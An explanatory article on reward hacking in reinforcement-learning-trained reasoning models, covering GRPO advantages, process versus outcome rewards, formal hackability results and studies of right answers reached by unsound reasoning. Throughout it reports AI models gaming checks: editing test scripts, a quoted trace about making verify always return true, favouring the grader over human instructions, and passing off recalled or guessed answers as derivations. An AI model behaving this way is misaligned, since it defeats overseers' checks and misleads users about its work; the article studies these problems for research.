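# Whether rewarding the reasoning process reduces reward hacking in reasoning models

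## How reasoning models are rewarded, and what reward hacking means

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy.

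In most of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a policy that guesses the answer, recalls it from earlier training or picks it up from a misleading hint gets the same reward as one that works it out. Many researchers want to score the reasoning as well, so that answers reached in these ways get less reward. Critics worry mainly that the policy may learn to exploit whatever scores the reasoning, and that the written reasoning may not be what produces the answer.

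### Training on answers that a program can check

The standard method for rewarding reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that a program can check the result without human judgement, by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests.

In a typical round of training, the developer has the policy attempt a problem with a known answer several times, say eight. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so the eight traces differ, and their answers may differ too. The program gives each response a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

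A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives every response in the group an advantage, a measure of how much better the response scored than its siblings:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose two of the eight responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six of the eight are right, each right response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

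The formula does not take into account how a response earned its reward. In the basic version, every word of a response gets the same advantage, so a right answer reinforces the whole trace before it, including any mistakes. The rarer a right answer is, the larger its advantage, which reaches about +2.65 when only one response in eight is right. If the problem is too hard for the policy to solve by reasoning, that single success may well be a lucky guess or an exploit, and the update reinforces it more strongly than it would a success on an easy problem.

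In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls it "almost tautologically true" that training strengthens whatever exploits succeed during training. As direct evidence, the survey cites an experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred, then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training went on.

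### One problem, two kinds of reward

Take a school arithmetic problem. A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each, burns 6, and packs the rest in bags of 5. How many bags does the baker fill? The table shows two traces that a policy might write, with a score for each step.

| Step | Sound trace | Score | Faulty trace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rolls | 3 × 12 = 36 | 1 | 3 × 12 = 34 | 0 |
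| Take away the burnt ones | 36 − 6 = 30 | 1 | 34 − 6 = 30 | 0 |
| Divide into bags | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 1 | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 1 |
| Final answer | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

An outcome reward depends only on the last row. Both traces end in 6, so both earn a reward of 1 and GRPO reinforces them equally, even though the faulty trace contains two errors that happen to cancel.

A process reward depends on the trace itself. The grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward, may score each step separately, as in the table, or give one verdict on the whole trace. The last step of the faulty trace scores 1 because the division is correct given the line before it. The designer must then combine the three scores into one reward for training. Averaging them would give the faulty trace a third of the full reward, while taking the lowest score would give it none.

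A calculator could grade sums like these, but no such program exists for most reasoning, so the grader is a person, a general-purpose language model with written instructions, or a process reward model (PRM), which is a model trained to score each step of a trace. A PRM reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs a number for the newest step, often interpreted as the probability that the step is correct. OpenAI trained a well-known early PRM on human labels for the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A program that compares an answer with "6" hardly ever errs, but a person or a model judging an argument sometimes does, and a policy will come across those mistakes during training.

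### A proxy and what it stands for

Both kinds of reward are proxies. The developer wants a model that can solve problems, including ones nobody has posed yet, and no program can measure that directly. So the developer measures something related, such as the share of training problems on which the model's final answer matches the reference answer.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can go wrong. Reward hacking, in their account, is what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect, and J₂(π) for its total true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

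J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ looks like progress by the proxy and is a loss in fact.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it earns 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This proxy is hackable because it reverses the owner's preference. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is also incomplete, but it is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preference between two policies. Even a reward that counts all three rooms equally is hackable if the owner values the kitchen more than the other two together, because the robot earns more for cleaning those two than for cleaning the kitchen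 alone. Small changes in what the owner wants can therefore make an unhackable proxy hackable, and Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxy is unhackable once every possible policy is allowed.

A hackable reward isn't always hacked, since training may never reach the bad policy, but it often is. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a study that built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

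Other definitions are looser. The US standards agency NIST describes the problem as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward", without mentioning a loss. The faulty trace in the baker problem fits NIST's wording because it is a shortcut that bypasses the intended reasoning. Under the formal definition, there is no loss yet if the true reward counts only right answers, because the trace's answer is right. The loss occurs when a policy with the same habits is given a problem where its errors don't cancel. Whether a shortcut is a harmful hack therefore depends on how the policy does on other problems, which the training reward does not measure.

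### Tampering, unsound reasoning and spurious cues

People use "reward hacking" for several rather different things, and a process reward has a better chance against some of them than others.

The most flagrant kind is tampering with the check. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests for this by giving a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) a programming problem in a directory that also holds a list of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can open and change any file, so it can edit the script to make every test pass, or write a "solution" that reads the expected outputs from the list. *EvilGenie* also removes 30% of the original tests, up to ten, without telling the agent, so a solution that only copies the visible answers should fail the hidden tests. Strictly speaking, only editing the script is tampering. Copying the answers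 games the check without changing it, although Skalse and colleagues consider that boundary imprecise.

A process reward can in principle detect tampering if the grader reads the agent's actions as well as its prose, because the record includes any edits to the test script. The trace often reveals tampering too. Rogero quotes one from an OpenAI model in training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In one benchmark that Rogero cites, the trace included an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes. A simpler remedy is to lock the test files. Rogero finds general agreement that making environments harder to exploit reduces hacking. Hacking still occurs, however. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

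A policy can also reach a right answer by unsound reasoning, as with the baker's cancelling errors. The check works as designed, and the fault lies entirely in how the policy got the answer. Looking the answer up is the same kind of shortcut when the task was to work it out. The coding company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. By Rogero's account, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful repairs had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. Process rewards look most promising for these shortcuts, because the flaw is usually in the text. A grader that can do the arithmetic will mark "3 × 12 = 34" as wrong whatever the final answer, but subtler errors get past both people and models.

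A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being what makes it right. Rogero describes a model trained to identify pneumonia in chest scans, which learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The model learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement, so the fault can arise whenever training relies on a measure that stands in for something else, even without RLVR. A reasoning model could similarly learn to pick the longest option if it trained on multiple-choice questions where that option is usually correct.

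Spurious cues are the hardest of these cases for a process reward. If the trace contains the words "the longest option is usually right", a grader can withhold reward. But a policy can choose the longest option because of its length and then write a plausible argument for it, and the grader can evaluate only the argument. The grader may catch a flaw in it, but if the argument is sound, the response earns full reward, and the update may reinforce the reliance on length along with the argument.

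### How often frontier models do it

The best current comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Of two models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%. Scores vary much more across all 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are large. For Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

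The best models now rarely cheat on ordinary tasks, but they can cheat much more often on harder or more tempting ones. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The independent evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of its tries at an early version of one set of tasks. There is also no clear trend with capability. Two of the comparisons that Rogero collects found that more capable models mostly hack more, with one developer's models as the exception in each, and another found that they hack less.

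Reward hacking is also hard to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that detection usually relies on human inspection or a language model judge, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This works for exploits that leave evidence in the environment, but not for correct answers reached through bad arithmetic. To find out how common those are, someone has to read the reasoning traces.

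## Right answers from wrong reasoning

The case for process rewards starts from the premise that outcome rewards often go to responses with unsound reasoning. To test this, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 9,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward. Annotators then read 403 of its responses with right answers and judged 152 of them (38%) to be false positives, meaning that the answer was right but the reasoning was unsound.

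### Six kinds of false positive

To classify the errors, Yuan and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 170 competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, and four annotators applied it to the responses and noted any errors it didn't cover. The final list has six types.

| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
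| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

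Some of these cases are much worse than others. A good student might forget to rule out x = 0, and the method would still be sound. A miracle step, where the right expression appears with no valid derivation, replaces the method. Miracle steps make up 21 of the 131 cases in the table, about one in six, so the policy skipped the reasoning altogether much less often than the 38% might suggest.

One trace with a miracle step answers an olympiad problem, which asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers such that, for every n,

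f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1 = g^(f(n))(n) + f^(g(n)+1)(n).

The exponents stand for repeated application, so f²(n) means f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The policy first tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, and at n = 1 the equation becomes 1 = 2. It tries f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n and gets 2 = 4. Then it writes down the correct pair, although nothing in the trace leads there. It checks this pair only at n = 1, and its argument that no other pair works relies on miscalculating f(f(n)) as n² instead of n. The problem requires a valid argument for ruling out other pairs, but an outcome reward still gives the trace full credit because the final answer is correct.

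### Lucky answers and repeated sampling

Researchers often report pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled responses has the right answer. Lucky answers can inflate this measure. If unsound reasoning reaches the right answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer is 47% in 64 samples and over 99.9% in 1,024.

Yuan and colleagues compared this standard measure with a verified one, which counts a response only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also judges its reasoning sound. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, the outcome-trained policy's verified rate levelled off at around 64 samples, and the gap between the two measures grew with more samples. At 1,024 samples, the verified rate was 26.7%, 31.2 percentage points below the standard rate.

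The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because Gemini is a stricter judge than the human annotators. Across responses from this policy and another that Yuan and colleagues trained with a process reward, Gemini rejected 93 of the 555 that the annotators found sound and accepted only 9 of the 304 that they found unsound.

### Answers within reach without reasoning

To find out where miracle steps come from, Yuan and colleagues had the policy answer problems without writing out any reasoning. They listed its top 64 candidate answers using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the model writes. The correct answer was among these for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems on which the policy had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for those with other kinds of false positive.

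Blind guessing would do far worse, even with 64 attempts, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. A rough sense of the answer's size could help. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 1012, 675, 808 and 506. Yuan and colleagues think that memorised answers also contribute, because the policy did about as well on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions and an estimate of size is less useful. They acknowledge that the link between miracle steps and memory is only a correlation. Although the policy could have reached these answers without reasoning, it may not have done so in any particular trace.

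*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of memorisation in a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores on some benchmarks rise even after training with random or deliberately wrong rewards. Given only part of a benchmark question, the model could often complete the question and answer it, which suggests that it had seen the test before. Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the policy that Yuan and colleagues trained, showed the same pattern, but models from two other families did not.

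Training on spurious rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more confident of the right answers on one of these benchmarks but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Yan and colleagues traced the recall of stored answers to particular neurons, and could strengthen or suppress its effect on benchmark scores by scaling those neurons' activity. Reinforcement learning can therefore trigger such recall, but because this experiment used spurious rewards, it doesn't show how often ordinary RLVR does so.

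### Stronger models and harder problems

Yuan and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. They selected problems that the small outcome-trained policy had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but where every right answer was a false positive. Each leading model answered each problem once. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini.

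These rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems, because the selection favours answers that are easier to reach than to justify. o4-mini also wrote very terse solutions, which may have inflated its rate. Still, the larger models made some of the same mistakes. In one problem, the task was to find how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. Claude found the right pair by trial, tried a few others without success, and answered that there was only one.

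*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics, physics and chemistry for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut such as searching, guessing or recall. Trying candidates is legitimate if the problem calls for it and the solution rules out the alternatives. In one hacked solution, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that the percentage matched, but never calculated the percentages for the other possible compounds.

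Experts with PhDs in the three subjects labelled 300 solutions without seeing an automatic detector's verdicts. Ren and colleagues used these labels to build a better detector, a panel of three language models that vote, with no model judging its own work. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers on the two harder sets, the panel flagged 8.2% from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison.

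The panel missed 39% of the hacks experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in the expert-labelled sample, where about a third of solutions were hacks. At the same error rates, though, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, so their lower rates could well be too high.

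The definition also covers some sound reasoning. One model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory, but the match proves the answer because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. A grader that looks only for mistakes would find none here. When they tried a model that checks individual steps, it passed about 15% of hacked solutions and flagged 53% of clean ones for small slips.

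They also told three of the models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, the hacking rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. The share of answers that were correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the correct answers lost had therefore come from shortcuts, which the models rarely replaced with proper derivations.

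Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR is the cause, because guessing and checking always beats giving up when only the final answer counts. They didn't test this with a training experiment, and their comparison of successive model versions is inconclusive. Newer GPT and Gemini models hacked less than older ones, but Claude Opus's hacking rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with version 4.8.

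### The argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Even if outcome rewards reinforce some unsound reasoning, training may still eliminate it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that it does, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

For a given problem, let p be the probability that the policy writes a sound trace. Let α be the probability that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an unsound one does. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. With a large group of responses, some right and some wrong, the expected GRPO advantages are

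sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound traces: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound traces have a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. Suppose that 30% of traces are sound, and that sound traces succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. The average reward is 0.41, and the expected advantages are about +1.00 for sound traces and −0.43 for unsound ones.

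These are averages, however. An unsound trace that reaches the right answer still gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as a sound one. Unsound traces do worse on average because four in five of them reach the wrong answer. In this example, 34% of right answers come from unsound reasoning, which is close to the rate that the annotators found. If the share of sound traces rose to 80% and the success rates stayed the same, only about 5% of right answers would come from unsound reasoning. Outcome rewards can therefore reinforce much unsound reasoning early in training and still reduce it over time.

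Wen and colleagues developed this argument in reply to Yue and colleagues (2025), who in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* used pass@K (the same measure as pass@N) to argue that RLVR mainly helps a model find right answers in fewer attempts. Given enough attempts, the untrained base model catches up with the trained one and overtakes it. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's extra successes are lucky. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one response with both a right answer and sound reasoning. If D of G sampled responses meet both conditions, then for each problem

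CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that two of eight responses have the right answer but only one of those is sound. For K = 4, ordinary pass@K is 79% and CoT-Pass@K is 50%.

Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version of itself trained with DAPO, an open RLVR recipe, when both were measured by ordinary pass@K. When they were measured by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 samples. Memorised answers can't explain the 2025 result, because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it had no advantage on a third that included many physics problems.

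A small DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, checking each trace several times, and Wen and colleagues inspected some of its verdicts by hand. In the 2026 conference version, they note that the policy may instead have learned to write traces in which this judge finds no errors. But in a test that depends less on the judge, they fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of training. Later traces produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in them. Many of the rejected late traces may therefore be largely good reasoning with a local mistake.

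### When memorised or guessable answers break the condition

The theorem requires α to be greater than β, meaning that sound traces are more likely than unsound ones to end in the right answer. Wen and colleagues count a trace as sound only if it is accurate and complete, so α should usually be high. But β can be nearly as high if the policy has memorised the answer, because it can then give that answer after almost any trace. Both expected advantages then shrink towards zero, and training no longer favours sound reasoning. Easily guessed answers, such as small whole numbers or multiple-choice options, also raise β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail and that training may then reinforce unsound traces.

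Training can also reinforce a particular shortcut even when the condition holds overall. By the same algebra, a type of trace that succeeds with probability s has an expected advantage of (s − μ)/σ. In the earlier example, where the average success rate is 41%, a shortcut that works 60% of the time has an expected advantage of about +0.39, even though unsound traces as a whole have a negative one. Training reinforces this shortcut until the policy's average success rate passes 60%, and then starts to discourage it. Training never starts to discourage a memorised answer that is always right, because the average success rate can't exceed 100%.

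On some hard problems, a rewarded shortcut doesn't become reliable. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models and looked at the problems each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Between 17% and 30% of these stayed below 10% after training, even though the model had sometimes earned a reward on them. In the smallest model, right answers to these problems came with poorer reasoning than right answers to other hard problems, and the reasoning hardly improved with training. In one example, the task is to find the volume of a region where no coordinate is negative. The model describes a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, calculates its area as 256, and multiplies by an unjustified 1/8 to get the correct answer, 32. Having more right answers to learn from didn't fix the low success rates on such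 problems. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model represents these problems badly from the start.

Other evidence suggests that flawed reasoning can persist as accuracy rises. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning behind three models' right answers, and found flaws in 20% to 40% of those answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30% instead of falling, as one would expect from the theorem. They conclude that flawed reasoning helps a weak model reach right answers early in training but holds it back later.

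In the training run that Wen and colleagues studied, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose, but after 400 steps it was still only about 70% for the median problem. By then, the policy almost always gave the right answer to most of the training problems they tracked. An outcome reward provides no training signal when every response in a group is right, so it cannot remove the remaining flaws in the reasoning.

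## The argument that rewarding the reasoning removes the shortcut

If a shortcut earns as much reward as sound reasoning, the obvious remedy is to stop rewarding the shortcut. A gated reward gives a response 1 only if its final answer is right and a grader also judges its reasoning sound. A reader commenting on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* wrote that a reward which "evaluates the end conditioned on the means" should reduce hacked reasoning. The argument needs four premises, and each one lets a developer conclude more.

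1. Outcome rewards reinforce shortcuts. If so, there is something to fix, but scoring the reasoning may not fix it.
2. A grader can tell sound traces from shortcuts. If this holds as well, a developer can use the grader to discard badly reasoned answers from a finished model, and a gated reward will favour sound traces when training begins.
3. The grader can still tell them apart after the policy has trained against it. If this holds too, training makes visible shortcuts rare.
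4. The written reasoning is what produces the answer. Only then does removing shortcuts from the text also remove them from the way the policy gets its answers, so that it does better on problems where the shortcut would fail.

Critics mainly doubt the last two premises. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that works early in training may miss hacks later. A better grader could help with that, but not with a shortcut that never appears in the policy's written reasoning.

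### Eight responses to one problem

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a problem. Two reason soundly and get the right answer, three get the right answer by a shortcut, and three get it wrong. The table shows the advantage GRPO gives each response under an outcome reward, a gated reward with a perfect grader, and a gated reward whose grader mistakenly accepts one of the shortcuts.

| Responses | Outcome reward | Perfect grader | One shortcut accepted |
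|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound and right | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| 3 right by shortcut | +0.77 | −0.58 | +1.29 for one, −0.77 for two |
| 3 wrong | −1.29 | −0.58 | −0.77 |

Under the outcome reward, five responses earn 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. All five get the same advantage, and the shortcuts receive more total reinforcement because there are more of them. With a perfect grader, only the two sound responses earn 1. The mean falls to 0.25, the advantage of a sound response more than doubles, and the shortcuts get the same negative advantage as wrong answers in GRPO.

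When the grader accepts one of the three shortcuts, that response gets an advantage of +1.29, more than it would have got under the outcome reward, because the gate makes success rarer. The average advantage of the three shortcuts is still about −0.09, because the grader rejected the other two. If it had accepted two, the average would have been +0.33.

The gate helps less if the policy can't yet solve the problem properly. If five of eight responses take the shortcut and the other three are wrong, a perfect grader gives all eight a reward of 0. This doesn't reinforce the shortcut, but it doesn't teach the policy how to solve the problem either. If the grader accepts only one of the shortcuts, that response gets an advantage of +2.65.

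### How many mistakes the grader can make

Over many groups, what matters is how much each strategy earns on average. Let p(sound) be the chance that an attempt to reason properly gives the right answer, and p(shortcut) the chance that the shortcut does. The true-accept rate is the share of sound, correct traces that the grader accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of correct shortcut traces that it accepts. The shortcut earns more than honest reasoning when

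p(shortcut) × false-accept rate > p(sound) × true-accept rate.

If the shortcut gives the right answer 95% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of sound traces, the difficulty of the problem determines how high the false-accept rate can be before the shortcut earns more reward than sound reasoning.

| Sound attempts that succeed | Tolerable false-accept rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47% |
| 25% | 24% |
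| 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% |

A poor grader is enough if the policy can solve a problem half the time, but if it succeeds only one time in twenty, the grader must catch more than 95% of the shortcuts. Developers want to train on problems that the policy mostly fails, but those are also the problems where shortcuts offer the greatest advantage and reasoning is hardest to check.

In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 3% of unsound traces and 83% of sound ones. With that grader, honest reasoning would receive more reward than the same 95% shortcut as long as it succeeded at least 3.4% of the time. With Ren and colleagues' panel of models, which missed far more hacks, it would have to succeed about 45% of the time. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a bad solution. But Ren and colleagues' solutions also came from stronger models and often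 from harder problems, where a developer would most need the gate. Both sets of rates were measured on fixed collections of traces, so they don't show whether either grader would stay accurate while a policy was being trained to satisfy it.

Sound reasoning can earn more reward than the shortcut on average while the shortcut still earns more on hard problems. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of sound traces and 20% of shortcuts, and sound attempts succeed 50% of the time on easy problems and 5% of the time on hard ones. If half the training problems are easy and half are hard, sound reasoning earns an average of 0.25 and the shortcut 0.19, so a policy limited to one strategy would do better to reason soundly. But a policy that can recognise hard problems earns the most by reasoning soundly on the easy ones and taking the shortcut on the hard ones, where it earns 0.19 instead of 0.045.

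### A more forgiving threshold, and why it doesn't apply

Research on noisy rewards has arrived at a condition that is much easier to meet. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) models a verifier, meaning anything that decides whether a response earns the reward, by its false-accept rate ρ⁺ and its false-reject rate ρ⁻. Let r* be 1 if a response deserves the reward and 0 if it doesn't. If the errors depend only on r*, the average reward for a response is

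ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

The ρ⁺ at the front is the same for every response, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is the correct signal multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which equals the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that errors mostly slow learning when J is positive, but that when J is zero or negative, training stagnates or makes the policy worse, however much computation the developer uses.

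A grader can score well on this test and still reward the shortcut more than sound reasoning. Suppose it accepts 90% of sound traces and 10% of shortcuts, which gives it an excellent J of 0.8. On a problem where sound attempts succeed 5% of the time, a gated reward with this grader averages 0.095 for the shortcut and 0.045 for sound reasoning.

The two results differ because the false accepts go to different responses. The noise model assumes that every undeserving response has the same chance of acceptance, including an honest attempt that ends in a wrong answer. Honest reasoning would then earn 0.14 in total, 0.045 from its successes and 0.095 from wrongly accepted failures, while the shortcut would earn 0.10. Under a gated reward, a program has already rejected the wrong answers, so failed honest attempts earn nothing and nearly all the false accepts go to responses that got the right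 answer in the wrong way.

The ratio of the two acceptance rates is therefore a better guide than their difference. A grader that accepts 50% of sound traces and 10% of shortcuts has a J of 0.4, and so does one that accepts 90% of sound traces and 50% of shortcuts. When the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, the stricter grader favours honest reasoning if that reasoning succeeds more than 19% of the time, while the more lenient grader requires more than 53%. *Rate or Fate?* also finds that, at the same J, a high false-accept rate is often more damaging than a high false-reject rate, though that finding concerns the speed of learning.

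*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the noise model on programming tasks, using real test suites that passed some wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average. J was therefore positive, and the noise model predicted that wrong solutions would not multiply. Their share drifted down in one of the three families tested and stayed flat in the other two even when training continued for twice as long. But close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be predicted in advance. Similarly, a grader of reasoning that is accurate on average could still reliably reward the shortcut on a few kinds of problem.

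### Why no grader can give a guarantee

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never reverses the true order of two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the policy may be any stochastic policy, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The reason is that policies can be mixed in any proportion. If a proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, they share a best policy and a worst one. A mixture can follow the best policy some fraction of the time and the worst one otherwise. Suppose some other policy ties with the 40% mixture by the proxy and with the 60% mixture by the true reward. The 50% mixture then beats that policy by the proxy and loses to it by the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. The two fractions must therefore be equal for every policy,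 so the two rewards rank all policies identically. This simple version needs policies that can choose at the start which behaviour to follow, but Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose afresh in each state.

A gated reward, which credits a right answer only if a grader accepts the reasoning, illustrates the theorem. Suppose the true reward counts only right answers reached by sound reasoning, and the grader accepts 90% of sound traces and 5% of shortcuts. A policy that always takes a successful shortcut earns a proxy reward of 0.05 and a true reward of zero. A policy that solves the problem soundly 4% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer earns a proxy reward of 0.036 and a true reward of 0.04. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Such a pair of policies exists for any false-accept rate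 above zero.

However, the loss in this example is tiny, and a policy that always reasoned soundly and succeeded would earn 0.9, far more than either. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how much damage to expect. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict.

The theorem also holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that almost always take the same action in a given state. It doesn't hold for every finite set of policies. If the only possible policies were to always reason soundly, always take the shortcut or always answer wrongly, the gated reward above would be unhackable, since it never reverses the true order. A language model's weights can produce infinitely many policies but not every possible one, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of restricted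 infinite sets, one that allows a non-trivial unhackable proxy and one that doesn't.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability far too restrictive and propose a weaker condition. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

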